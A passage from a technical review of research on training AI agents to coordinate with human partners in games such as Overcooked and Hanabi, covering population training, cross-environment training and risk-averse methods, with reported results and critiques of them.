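The generative model helped with all three simulated populations, though the gain for the maximum-entropy population in Counter Circuit was not significant. Results with human recordings alone were mixed, probably because there were too few recordings. In Multi-strategy Counter, training with an ordinary clone beat training directly with any of the simulated populations. This was surprising because earlier work had found fictitious co-play better than cloning. The steered model's advantage over the clone was not significant in Multi-strategy Counter (p = 0.43) but was large in Counter Circuit.

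Liang and colleagues say the steered agent is 60% and 43% better than the strongest earlier methods, but the scores in the table imply 20% and 9%. Some of their p-values are also below 10⁻⁵⁰, which is implausibly small for 80 people, so the analysis may have treated related measurements as independent.

The generative model also can't produce a strategy that is absent from its data. CoMeDi's partners never used tomatoes in the new kitchen, so the model trained on them didn't either, and agents trained with it did badly with people. Overfitting to a few human games can also hurt performance. In an earlier round of tests with people, retraining the whole model on the human games gave a score of 34 in Multi-strategy Counter, compared with 104 when only the decoder was retrained. Later, a stronger penalty on changing the model removed most of this difference.

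### Keeping the agent's own play human-like

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used far more data, about 240,000 online games of two-player Hanabi. In this cooperative card game, players see each other's cards but not their own, and use a limited number of hints to work out which cards to play. A perfect score is 25, and three wrong plays reduce the score to zero.

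A clone of these players predicted 63.6% of their moves. It scored 19.7 on average when paired with itself, while the human games averaged 15.9. One reason is that the clone always took its most likely action, which filters out occasional mistakes. An agent trained with this clone may therefore get too little practice with real people's errors.

Hu and colleagues' first step was to model players at several skill levels. They combined the clone with a search program that estimates each action's value, Q(a), by simulating how the game might continue. The simulated player chooses actions with probability

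P(a) ∝ H(a) exp(Q(a)/λ)

where H(a) is the clone's probability for the action. This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/λ, weighted by how often people choose each action. Suppose people choose a certain move only 10% of the time, although it is worth 2 points more than the alternative. The simulated player chooses it 12% of the time if λ is 10 and 45% of the time if λ is 1. A smaller λ therefore produces a stronger but less typical player. Hu and colleagues generated 250,000 games with λ around 1, 2, 5 and 10, and trained a new partner model on them.

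The second step was to train an agent with this partner model. To discourage strange moves that work only because of flaws in the model, they had the agent choose the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + λ log H(a)

with λ = 0.1. With this setting, a move that people make once in 1,000 turns must be worth about 0.62 points more than a move they make half the time before the agent prefers it.

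Finally, the agent ran a search before each move during real games. The search stayed close to the trained policy unless another move looked much better. It was meant to prevent disasters in situations the agent hadn't met in training.

In the first test, 56 people of varied skill each played one game with this agent, one with an ordinary best response to the clone, and one with a human expert they didn't know. Their average scores were 17.2, 16.7 and 14.5, and the difference between the two agents was well within chance. The 17 beginners averaged about 14.5 with the new agent and 14.8 with the ordinary one, but only 9.1 with the experts. The 14 people who were experts scored 23.1 with another expert and less than 20 with either agent. Agents trained on the games of ordinary players may therefore suit beginners better than a skilled stranger does, though these groups are small.

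In a second test, experts played repeatedly with both agents. They averaged 22.2 points with the new agent and 21.2 with the ordinary one (p = 0.097), and reached a perfect score in 32% of games with the new agent and 23% with the ordinary one (p = 0.058). The results favour human-like training but are inconclusive. Hu and colleagues did not test the three steps separately, so it is unclear which of them contributed to any gain.

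### Describing behaviour in words

*Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes, 2026) uses language instead of an unlabelled z to represent why people act differently in the same situation. Its method, MIMIC, gives recordings of human play to a vision-language model, which writes a short first-person description of what distinguishes the behaviour in each recording. These descriptions stand in for the players' "inner speech", although nobody recorded what the players were thinking.

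MIMIC then trains two networks. One learns to generate a numerical version of such a description from recent images of the game. The other predicts the player's next action from the current state and the description. During play, the first network produces a new description at regular intervals. A designer can also give it an initial written description of the desired behaviour.

In Cramped Room, the MIMIC agent scored 151.8 with a human proxy, compared with 115.8 for an otherwise similar clone without inner speech. In Asymmetric Advantages, the scores were 227.6 and 215.8. Trivedi and colleagues did not test MIMIC with real people or train another agent as a best response to it, so its value as a training partner is unknown.

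Language may account for only part of the benefit. In a task where a robot arm lines up a box, replacing the descriptions with random numbers also gave better results than the ordinary clone, though not as good as MIMIC's. Trivedi and colleagues tested written instructions in the same task, and GPT-4o rated how well the behaviour matched them at about 4 out of 5. If written instructions also work in Overcooked, a designer could ask for a cook who always carries onions the long way round without finding more recordings of that behaviour.

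### How much can recordings guarantee?

Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents*, asked whether an agent needs recordings if its partners are sensible enough. The final bounds are in the published version, Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin (2025), *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate in Populations of Socially Rational Agents*. Both versions study two players who repeat a simple game for T rounds, choosing from N actions in each round. Each player's payoffs depend on their type, which the other player doesn't know.

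In one example, an experienced surgeon and an inexperienced one operate together repeatedly. Each can work quickly, at a moderate pace or cautiously. They do best if both are cautious, which gives each a payoff of 7. If the experienced surgeon works quickly, assuming the colleague is equally experienced, but the colleague is cautious, each gets only 3.

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues assume that each partner is consistent and that partners are compatible with one another. A partner is consistent if, over the whole series, it earns nearly as much as the best fixed action would have earned against the other player's choices. Partners are compatible if any two of them do about as well as they would in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for one player without harming the other.

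Even together, these assumptions aren't enough for a newcomer to work out how to cooperate. Members of a group may use an arbitrary sequence of actions, like a secret handshake, to recognise each other and reveal their types. Another equally sensible group can use a different handshake. An agent with no recordings can't know which one to use, and if it chooses wrong, its partner may switch to a strategy that protects itself but never reveals what it wants.

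Recordings can reveal the handshake, but the agent may need a great many. Suppose the handshake takes k rounds and the agent has K recorded series. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues prove that for some groups, the partner's expected total loss is at least proportional to

(T − k) × min( 1/2, (Nᵏ⁻² − 1)/(2K + 1) )

With ten actions and a six-round handshake, reducing the second factor to 1% takes about 500,000 recordings. Each extra round multiplies this number by ten.

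Plain imitation is even harder, because the agent must copy the group's behaviour for the whole series. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues instead have the agent imitate for only the first m rounds and then commit to a fixed strategy. To choose that strategy, the agent draws one of the partner's actions at random, weighted by how often the partner used each. It then keeps playing the mix of actions it used when the partner took that action. If both surgeons were always cautious in the first m rounds, the agent stays cautious. A consistent partner will then learn to respond well. On average, the partner's best response to the fixed strategy gives them at least as high a payoff as before.

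The agent now needs enough recordings to imitate m rounds instead of T. In the bound on the partner's average loss per round, the part due to imperfect imitation is at most

N²⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾ × m × log K / K

The remaining terms reflect how far the partners are from being perfectly consistent and compatible. If the surgeons have three options and operate together 100 times, imitating all 100 operations gives this formula a factor of about 10⁹⁶. Imitating only the first five reduces the factor to about 530,000.

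Even with this large improvement, keeping the imitation term below a tenth of the payoff range would take over 500 million recordings. The bound covers the worst case, so far fewer might be enough for a real group with simple conventions.

The guarantee also requires partners who learn from experience. A novice in Counter Circuit who never notices that onions can be passed across the counter is not consistent, because passing them would have earned more. If the agent commits to waiting at the counter for this novice's onions, it could wait for the rest of the game.

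## Training with partners of many skill levels and habits

A designer with no recordings of people, or too few, can train the agent with many different simulated partners and hope that the next person resembles one of them. These partners form a partner population, a set of K fixed policies from which the program draws a partner for each game. If Hₖ is the k-th policy in the set, the agent's policy A maximizes the average score

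(1/K) × Σ J(A, Hₖ)

The training partners can all differ from the person the agent will work with, as long as the agent's response to one of them also works with that person.

An agent that sees only the current state has to treat all these partners alike, so it learns a compromise. An agent with memory can respond to what its partner has done so far. Suppose a third of the partners are untrained, a third half-trained and a third fully trained, and they step towards the pot 1/6, 1/2 and 9/10 of the time, respectively, when holding an onion. After three steps towards the pot, the partner is fully trained with probability 85%. After three steps in other directions, the partner is untrained with probability 82%, and the agent should load the pot itself. Nobody tells the agent which partner it has, and its network doesn't explicitly calculate these probabilities, but training strengthens its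 use of memory because remembering the partner's steps leads to better choices and more reward.

### Fictitious co-play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced fictitious co-play, the best-known method of this kind, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They first trained 32 agents separately by self-play. The agents differed only in their random starting settings, but this was enough for them to settle on different conventions, such as which way to walk round the kitchen.

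Strouse and colleagues saved a copy of each agent every 10 million steps and kept three of them: the untrained network, the fully trained one, and the one whose score was closest to half the final score. This gave them 96 partners of varying skill from training only 32 agents. They then froze the partners, so a new agent would have to do all the adapting, and trained that agent, which had a memory, as a best response to the whole set.

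To test what the weaker copies add, Strouse and colleagues trained another agent with only the 32 fully trained partners. They also tried partners with different network designs, some with memory and some without. The table gives the average number of soups delivered in 540 steps, across five kitchens.

| Test partner | All three copies | Fully trained only | All three, varied networks | Fully trained only, varied networks |
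|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained network, acting at random | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

The fall from 8.6 to 1.0 is large but not very surprising, since the first agent had practised with untrained networks and the second only with experts. An agent that always has an expert partner does not need to learn the partner's half of the job. The fall from 10.6 to 4.7 with the human proxy is better evidence, because neither agent had trained with a model of people.

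Leaving out the weaker copies also cut the number of partners from 96 to 32, but this can't explain much of the loss. When Strouse and colleagues used all three copies of only four agents (12 partners), the new agent still delivered 8.4 soups with the proxy. The score levelled off at around 32 agents. They always removed the untrained and half-trained copies together, so it is unclear which matters more.

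### Playing with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online, each of whom played 20 one-minute games with various agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any other agent (p < 0.001 in each comparison). One of those other agents was trained without the weaker copies, so training with them helps with human partners too. Participants also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to every other agent, though only slightly over an agent trained with a behaviour-cloned partner (p = 0.047).

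That clone was trained on little data. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen and used half the data for the training partner, while Carroll and colleagues had typically recorded 16. The result therefore shows that a large simulated population can beat one clone built from very little data. Liang and colleagues found the reverse with a different kitchen and more recordings.

People stood still for much of each game. Self-play agents rarely meet a partner who does this in training, but a fictitious co-play agent often does, because some of its training partners are untrained or half-trained and get little done. The fictitious co-play agent moved more than any other agent in four of the five kitchens, which suggests that it was better at getting round people who were in the way. Several participants commented that some agents walked around them while others got stuck until the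 participant moved. The fictitious co-play agent also divided its work between two pots about as evenly as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

Even skilled players may stand still at times, because the game runs faster than people can act. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* reports that people typically take only three or four actions in every ten steps, so an agent that has learned to associate stillness with low skill could underestimate an expert.

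### Rewarding a population for variety

Different random starts do not guarantee different strategies. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, therefore made variety part of the partners' reward. They define the diversity of n policies in a given state as

(1/n) Σ entropy(πᵢ) + (1/n²) Σ KL(πᵢ ‖ πⱼ)

The first sum measures how varied each partner's own choices are. The second runs over all pairs of partners and measures how much their choices differ, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence can be infinite, which would disrupt training, and the number of pairs grows with the square of n. Zhao and colleagues therefore maximize a simpler quantity, the entropy of the average policy π̄, which they prove is never larger than the full measure. In practice, each partner receives

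R − α log π̄(a | s)

Here R is the game's reward and α sets the size of the bonus for variety. The bonus is larger for actions the population rarely takes. If the partners on average go clockwise 80% of the time at some corner, the logarithm term is 0.22α for going clockwise and 1.61α for going anticlockwise.

The simplified measure can give the same score to random behaviour and a mix of fixed habits. Suppose that in one population every cook picks a direction at random at each corner, while in another half the cooks always go clockwise and the other half always go anticlockwise. The average policy is 50–50 in both populations, so the entropy is 0.69 in both, but only the second population has habits that an agent can learn to recognise. The original measure would distinguish them.

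Too large a bonus also seems to produce noise. In Counter Circuit, the population's entropy rose from 0.99 with no bonus to 1.79 at the two highest values of α. This is the maximum for six actions (ln 6), so the average policy was choosing practically at random, most likely because the individual cooks were too.

Zhao and colleagues trained five such partners, saved a beginner, a middle and a best copy of each, and paired the final agent more often with the copies it scored worst with. They ranked the partners from the highest score with the agent to the lowest, and drew each with probability proportional to its rank raised to some power. With three partners and a power of 1, the easiest partner gets 1/6 of the games and the hardest gets 1/2. With a power of 3, the hardest gets 3/4. This pushes the agent towards a decent score with every partner. Zhao and colleagues prove that if one of the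 partners plays almost like a given person, the agent's lowest score with any training partner is an approximate floor for its score with that person.

Prioritising hard partners can backfire when a partner has very little skill. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners* describes this problem in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can serve a soup alone. Low-skill partners gave the agent almost no reward to learn from, so the sampling rule chose them even more often.

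When paired with a human proxy, the maximum-entropy agent outscored the other methods, including fictitious co-play with twice as many self-play agents, in all five kitchens. It also had the highest average score with real people, about the same as two people scored together. In Coordination Ring, it delivered soup clockwise or anticlockwise depending on where the person stood. The scores for self-play agents with people came from the earlier study by Carroll and colleagues, so part of the advantage over self-play could be due to different participants.

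### Different movements, same job

The maximum-entropy bonus rewards different actions, but two cooks can act differently while doing the same job. Teiletche and colleagues found that the self-play populations in their version of Overcooked consisted mostly of cooks who fetched onions. An agent trained with them by fictitious co-play rarely had to fetch onions, and in tests with four scripted partners it put none in the pot. The maximum-entropy agent added an onion only about once every five games. When each agent played with its least compatible partner, the fictitious co-play agent scored zero and the maximum-entropy agent 2.3, compared with 31.2 for the agent trained with partners whose styles a language model had described. The 31.2 score varied greatly between training runs.

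Training with a few partners that use different strategies may therefore help more than training with many similar ones. When Teiletche and colleagues trained agents with partners that had only one or two distinct styles, every agent failed completely with at least one test partner. With three or more styles, the worst scores improved sharply, but average scores improved little beyond four. Overcooked has few jobs to divide, so a more complicated task would presumably need more styles.

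Other designers vary the population with hidden rewards, as Yu and colleagues do, or by generating new partners from recorded games. CoMeDi finds incompatible conventions by rewarding partners for scoring poorly with each other. That reward alone would encourage sabotage, so each partner also practises from situations that arise when it plays with the others. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports that in a trial with 25 people, only the CoMeDi agent scored better than an expert human partner, by a margin that just reached significance (p = 0.045).

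### Does a half-trained network err like a beginner?

Fictitious co-play does not ensure that the weaker copies fail the way people do. An untrained network chooses its actions almost at random, while a human beginner has usually read the instructions and knows that the soup has to reach the serving counter. A half-trained network has the skills that were easiest to learn from reward, which may not be the ones people learn first.

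Chess is a good test because there are huge numbers of recorded games by players of every skill level. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) measured how often eight versions of Leela, a chess program that learns by self-play, chose the same moves as human players. The versions were saved at different points in Leela's training, and the players were rated from 1100 to 1900, roughly from weak to strong club players. If half-trained networks erred like weak players, the early versions should have matched those players best.

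The weakest version reported matched at most 26% of players' moves at any skill level, while the strongest matched up to 46%. One version in between matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. The early versions matched weak players slightly better than strong ones, but they were bad at predicting either.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained networks called Maia on human games, with a separate network for each skill level. These matched about half of human players' moves, and were most accurate for players near the level they had trained on. The Maia network for players rated 1100 matched the strongest Leela network on 57% of moves but matched the weakest on only 32%. So a weak chess player resembles a strong program more than a half-trained one, probably because most of a weak player's moves are sensible.

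Partners trained on human recordings can still make too few mistakes. *Otter* (2026), which describes a newer chess model trained on human games, reports that this model and all earlier human chess models predict too few blunders. As with the Hanabi clone, predicting the most common move filters out rare mistakes. A designer may have to choose between half-trained partners that make many unrealistic mistakes and cloned partners that make too few.

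Weaker copies are still useful despite the chess results. They improved scores with real people in the fictitious co-play study, and in 2026 Ahmad and colleagues used partly trained copies to vary the skill of their partners. Even if the copies' mistakes are unrealistic, an agent can learn from them to have another plan in case its partner doesn't do their share. But it won't learn which mistakes a beginner is most likely to make, so it can't prepare for those in particular.

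### Many kitchens and one partner

All these methods vary the partner and keep the kitchen fixed. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, did the opposite. They trained a single agent by self-play in a huge variety of kitchens, so that it maximized

E[ J(A, A; m) ]

where m is a kitchen drawn at random and both players use the policy A.

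Their simplest example shows why this might help with unfamiliar partners. Two players start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points when they stand on different green squares. A self-play pair may learn that the red player goes up and the blue player goes down, which fails if a new partner has learned the reverse. An agent trained with fictitious co-play learned to take whichever square its partner left free, but only for squares in those exact positions, and it failed when they moved. If the squares and starting positions change every game, memorising a route never helps. An agent trained this way scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on a grid it had never seen, where perfect play would score 0.955.

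For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. It takes the walls of one of the five standard layouts, places the pots, dispensers and counters at random, and may rotate the result. They excluded the standard kitchens from training. In tests in the standard kitchens with partners from separate training runs, the cross-environment agent outscored the methods that had trained there. In 100 other new kitchens, agents trained in a single kitchen scored zero.

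Eighty people played in Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. The cross-environment agent scored significantly higher with them than fictitious co-play did, but lower than E3T, a self-play method that mixes random moves into the partner's play and trains a network to predict the partner's actions. However, people rated the cross-environment agent higher than E3T, and it bumped into them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that it gives way and adapts even to a person whose plan is poor, which makes it pleasant to work with but lowers the score. E3T also had the advantage of training in the test kitchens.

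Further training in one kitchen improved the agent's scores there but made it perform worse in the 100 new ones. A designer who knows where the agent will work may accept that tradeoff, but a household robot would need to work well in many different kitchens.

### Partners who avoid part of the kitchen

State blocking produces a similar variety of behaviour without building new kitchens. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* describes a simulated partner that loses points for entering a chosen state, or coming close to it. Its reward is

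R − α Σ 1/(distance to blocked state + ε)

where α sets the size of the penalty, the sum runs over the blocked states, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A partner that has to avoid a square in the shortest corridor will take the long way round, and will do so on every trip. It is suboptimal but still competent, which makes it more like a person with an odd habit than like a half-trained network.

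Only the partner has information about which states are blocked. The agent plays half its training games with a copy of itself and half with such a partner, and it always earns the ordinary reward. It therefore has to learn to work around its partner's detours without making detours itself.

Blocking some states leaves a partner unable to do much, as when a cook can't go near the onions. The program therefore estimates ΔV, the reward that a partner loses when a state is blocked, and chooses that state with probability proportional to exp(−βΔV). At first β is zero, so the program samples all states equally. β rises to 1 by the end, when a state whose ΔV is three points higher than another's is chosen a twentieth as often.

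The table gives average scores when agents from separate training runs of the same method play together.

| Kitchen | Fictitious co-play | Maximum entropy | Cross-environment | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 107 | 83 | 52 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 166 | 143 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 227 | 205 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 140 | 43 | 81 | 160 |

In Counter Circuit, removing the blocked partners lowered the score from 168 to 38, removing the self-play partner lowered it to 69, and choosing blocked states without regard to ΔV lowered it to 119. Blocking one state at a time usually worked best.

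Jha and colleagues point out that agents from separate training runs can score well together because every run found the same convention. But the state-blocking agent also did best with partners trained by other methods. In tests with 40 people, it had the highest score in all five kitchens and the fewest collisions per delivery.

In the same table, cross-environment training ranks below fictitious co-play in three of the four kitchens, while Jha and colleagues found it clearly better on average. The amount of training may be one reason for the difference. Jha and colleagues trained every method for 3 billion steps. In the state-blocking comparison, only cross-environment training had that many, and fictitious co-play had 30 million. But fictitious co-play did better in the comparison that gave it less training, so differences in how the two groups implemented it probably matter too. Rankings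 from a single paper are therefore weak evidence about which method is best.

### Varying partners and kitchens together

Training agents in varied kitchens does not always stop them from learning arbitrary conventions. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* tests this with a game in which two players must meet at one of two goals. A single agent trained across many goal positions did well with new positions, but scored much lower when its partner was also new. Separately trained agents had learned different ways of choosing the goal, even though the goals kept moving.

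The proposed remedy, cross-environment co-play, combines both kinds of variety. The program trains several self-play agents across many generated kitchens and saves early, middle and late copies of each. It then trains a new agent with six of these agents and their copies, changing both the partner and the kitchen from game to game. Jha and colleagues had tried such a combination with a standard network and got poor results, so the new method adds a second task. From its memory of the game, z, and its own action, a, the agent must predict the next state. Training minimizes

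−log p(next state | z, a)

alongside maximizing reward. The next state depends on what the partner does as well as on the kitchen, so the agent can't predict it well without learning something about the partner. Removing this task clearly lowered scores with unfamiliar agents.

The co-play agent outscored the other methods on average in the five standard kitchens, although it had not trained in any of them and most of the other methods had. It also beat the earlier cross-environment agent in 100 other unseen kitchens, where the methods trained in one kitchen failed.

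In the human trial, 73 people each played one 200-step game with each of six agents, in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. The co-play agent scored significantly higher than the other five, which included fictitious co-play, maximum entropy, CoMeDi and the earlier cross-environment agent. People also rated it more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. The trial doesn't establish that co-play is the best method available, because it didn't include state blocking or E3T. E3T had already outscored the cross-environment agent in games with people.

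More varied partners do not seem to explain the gain. One measure of a population's variety is the entropy of its average policy minus the average entropy of its individual policies. This is zero for cooks who all choose directions at random and 0.69 for cooks split between two fixed directions. Across the five kitchens, the co-play partners scored 0.30, about the same as those in fictitious co-play (0.31) and below those in CoMeDi (0.43).

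The agent's memory also contains an estimate of its partner's skill. A simple classifier that read z classified simulated partners as early, middle or late copies more accurately than chance, and its accuracy improved during the game. It could not do this with the memory of the agent trained by self-play across kitchens. In games with people, the classifier's guesses loosely matched the players' experience, and those it labelled as late copies reported having played the most Overcooked. This suggests that weak networks and inexperienced people have something in common, but it could be as simple as how quickly they get things done.

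The agent also acts differently with partners of different skill. In one Coordination Ring situation, it is holding an onion, the upper pot contains two onions and the nearer right-hand pot contains one. With a well-trained partner, it tends to use the nearer pot, which saves time if the partner brings the next onion. With a weak partner, it tends to walk to the upper pot and add the third onion, so that at least one soup starts cooking. Nobody has yet altered the skill estimate inside the network to see whether the choice of pot changes. The estimate is coarse and reflects a partner's general ability more than their next action.

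## Training against deviations by the partner

Training with a population of partners prepares an agent for people who resemble one of them. Another approach is to start from one expected partner, usually the other agent in training, and look for a strategy that still works reasonably well when the partner departs from expected play. The designer does not try to predict how people behave. The difficulty is deciding how large a departure to prepare for.

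### How bad a partner to imagine

The most cautious approach is to prepare the agent for the worst possible partner. In the earlier common-payoff game, the agent can go right and get 5 points for certain, or go left and get 8 if the partner then chooses well and 1 if not. An agent that prepares for the worst goes right even if its partner errs only once in a thousand games. In a kitchen, the worst partner blocks the way to the serving counter for the whole game. No strategy scores with such a partner, so an agent learns nothing by training with it.

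A milder method lets the imagined partner do harm but penalizes it for straying from the expected partner. If H is the expected partner's policy and P the imagined partner's, the agent values its own policy A at

V(A) = min over P of [ J(A, P) + (1/τ) KL(P ‖ H) ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a single choice it is

KL(P ‖ H) = Σ P(h) log( P(h) / H(h) )

where the sum runs over the partner's actions h. Valuing strategies this way is called strategic risk aversion, and τ sets its strength. Zhang and Mazumdar (2026), in *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, describe P as an imaginary adversary that a larger τ constrains less. The word "strategic" means that the caution concerns other players' choices rather than chance events in the environment.

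For a single choice, the minimum has an exact solution. The imagined partner's probability of each action equals the expected partner's probability times exp(−τu), where u is the agent's payoff from that action, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Actions that hurt the agent therefore become more likely. For example, if the expected partner errs 10% of the time after the agent goes left, and the error lowers the agent's payoff, the imagined partner errs more than 10% of the time there.

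| τ | Imagined error rate | Value of going left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 7.30 |
| 0.1 | 18% | 7.03 |
| 0.2 | 31% | 6.67 |
| 0.5 | 79% | 5.12 |
| 1 | 99% | 3.29 |
| No limit on the partner | 100% | 1.00 |

The agent switches to the safe 5 points when τ passes about 0.52. If the partner errs only 10% of the time, the switch lowers the average score by 2.3 points per game. It raises the average score if the partner errs more than 43% of the time. Like β, τ depends on the scale of the payoffs.

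The penalty is infinite if P ever takes an action that H never takes, so an expected partner who never errs gives the agent no protection, however large τ is. The method works only if the expected partner's choices include some randomness.

### Adding noise to caution

Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, supplied that randomness by combining strategic risk aversion with quantal responses. Each player maximizes

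V(A) + ε × entropy(A)

In a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, neither player can raise this quantity by changing only their own policy. If τ is zero, the equilibrium is an ordinary quantal response equilibrium, with β = 1/ε in the logit version. If τ and ε both approach zero, it approaches a Nash equilibrium. If ε approaches zero while τ grows without limit, each player chooses a security strategy, which has the best worst-case payoff.

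Some papers define ε the opposite way. Gonzales and colleagues weight the entropy by 1/ε, so a large ε means nearly perfect choice in their work but very noisy choice here.

Mazumdar and colleagues wanted an equilibrium that programs could compute, since finding a Nash equilibrium can take impractically long. They prove that standard learning methods can find a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium if the players are cautious and noisy enough, and that the amounts of caution and noise required don't depend on the game's payoffs. Zhang and Mazumdar prove under broader conditions that there is only one such equilibrium, so separate training runs can't end in different conventions. But having only one equilibrium can also remove a useful convention, as too much noise did for the two cooks choosing a direction round Coordination Ring.

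Some evidence suggests that the equilibrium resembles human play. Mazumdar and colleagues examined 13 laboratory matching-pennies games, in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. For each game, they found values of τ and ε that brought the equilibrium within 1% of people's average choices. However, this is a fit rather than a prediction, and the model has four adjustable numbers (τ and ε for each player) to match only two averages. The games are also competitive rather than cooperative. Earlier experiments that Mazumdar and colleagues cite are more informative because they compared models, and those with both caution and noise predicted people's choices best.

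### Two robots and one object

*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to cooperation. In its games, the players share a reward but each also incurs a private penalty for effort, so these are not strictly common-payoff games.

In one example, two robots push an object towards a target at distance 1. If they push with forces a₁ and a₂, both lose ½(a₁ + a₂ − 1)² for missing the target, and each loses another ½aᵢ² for its own effort. At equilibrium, each robot's push varies randomly around an average of

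1 / (3 − τε/2)

(The paper's main text has τε instead of τε/2, but the derivation in its appendix gives the formula above.) The table shows the results for ε = 1 and omits constant terms that come from the noise.

| τ | Average push | Push each robot imagines from the other | Loss from missing | Loss from effort | Utility of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.056 | 0.056 | −0.111 |
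| 0.5 | 0.364 | 0.273 | 0.037 | 0.066 | −0.103 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.020 | 0.080 | −0.100 |
| 1.5 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.006 | 0.099 | −0.105 |
| Approaching 2 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | −0.125 |

Without caution, both robots push too little, because each counts its own effort but ignores the benefit to the other. Caution makes each robot plan for a weaker partner, so it pushes harder. At τ = 1, the extra push exactly makes up the shortfall, and both robots do as well as they can with equal pushes. Above τ = 1, they push too hard. From τ = 2 on, the imagined partner can cause an unlimited loss, and the calculation no longer works.

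Qu and colleagues prove that in all games with this structure, where the shared reward is quadratic in the total contribution, more risk aversion increases the shared reward as long as the equilibrium exists. The players' own utilities can still fall, as they do here above τ = 1, because they also depend on effort, which the theorem doesn't cover.

The gain in utility also depends on both robots being cautious. If the first has τ = 1 and the second has τ = 0, the first pushes 0.5 on average and the second cuts its push to 0.25. The object gets closer to the target than it would without caution, but the cautious robot's utility falls to −0.156 while its partner's rises to −0.063. A designer can choose an agent's caution but not a person's, and the person may do less when the agent does more.

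### Leaving the work to someone else

Qu and colleagues illustrate free-riding with a game in which each player either collaborates or does nothing. Both players receive 1 if at least one collaborates and 0 if neither does, but collaborating subtracts 0.4 from a player's own payoff.

With ε = 0.2 and no risk aversion, this game has three equilibria. In one, both players collaborate 56% of the time. In the other two, one player collaborates 88% of the time and the other 20%. At τ = 0.5, these unequal rates are closer, at 84% and 28%. The unequal equilibria disappear when τ exceeds about 0.83, and at τ = 1 the only equilibrium has both players collaborating 61% of the time.

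A free rider loses little if its partner is reliable, but a lot if the partner stops working. A cautious player gives more weight to the chance that the partner will stop, so it does some of the work itself.

Only one player in this game needs to collaborate, so free-riding doesn't hurt the pair that learned it. A pair with one worker and one free-rider averages 0.69 per player, compared with 0.60 for the cautious pair. Players paired with someone from a different training run do worse if both have the same role. Two free-riders average 0.27, because often neither does the work, and two workers average 0.63, because they duplicate effort. If roles combine at random, players trained without caution average 0.57, slightly below the cautious players' 0.60. The cautious players also avoid the 0.27 result.

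Qu and colleagues prove a general theorem for two-player games with a symmetric shared reward, the same private costs for both players and a finite number of actions. Let δ be the difference between the average costs that the two players pay. For each game and ε there is a constant C such that no equilibrium has free-riding greater than δ once

τ > C/δ²

The proof uses the fact that very cautious players judge their strategies almost entirely by the worst case. A strategy's worst case doesn't depend on what the partner actually does, so both players face nearly the same problem, and the entropy term gives that problem a single best solution. Their strategies therefore end up close to that solution, and so to each other.

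The guarantee is very loose. In the game above, the unequal equilibria disappear at τ = 0.83, but the guarantee rules out the original amount of free-riding only when τ exceeds about 160. This second figure restores a factor of ε that the printed proof drops. With τ that large, both players would collaborate about 95% of the time and nearly always duplicate each other's work.

### Training with an adversary on a leash

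In a game with many steps, finding the worst imagined partner for every version of the agent would take far too long. Qu and colleagues' algorithm, Strategically Risk-Averse Policy Optimization (SRPO), instead trains the imagined partner alongside the agent. With two agents, i and j, it works as follows:

1. Agent i plays a batch of steps with its own imagined partner, Pᵢ, instead of with agent j.
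2. A separate network, the critic, helps estimate how much better or worse each action turned out than expected.
3. The program updates agent i to increase J(Aᵢ, Pᵢ) + ε × entropy(Aᵢ).
4. It updates the imagined partner to decrease J(Aᵢ, Pᵢ) + (1/τ) KL(Pᵢ ‖ Aⱼ), which makes it harmful but keeps it close to agent j.
5. The program does the same for agent j, then starts again with the new policies.

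The two agents never play together while collecting training data. They affect each other only through the penalty in step 4, so as agent j improves, agent i's imagined partner has to change with it. With more than two players, one policy can control all the agents, and a single adversary can replace a random player in each game.

The updates use proximal policy optimization, a standard method that limits how much each update can change the probabilities of actions. Without imagined partners, the method is independent proximal policy optimization (IPPO), the only alternative in Qu and colleagues' comparison. Both methods interacted with each environment the same number of times and took about the same time.

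### From onions to arithmetic

The first test used a small grid inspired by Overcooked, with no soup to cook or serve. Two agents shared 1 point for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in the pot, but each lost 0.2 points for every move it made and 2 for a collision. These individual penalties gave each agent a reason to let the other do the moving. The IPPO pairs always learned to free-ride. When Qu and colleagues paired agents from 30 training runs with one another, scores depended heavily on whether a pair contained a worker and a free-rider or two free-riders.

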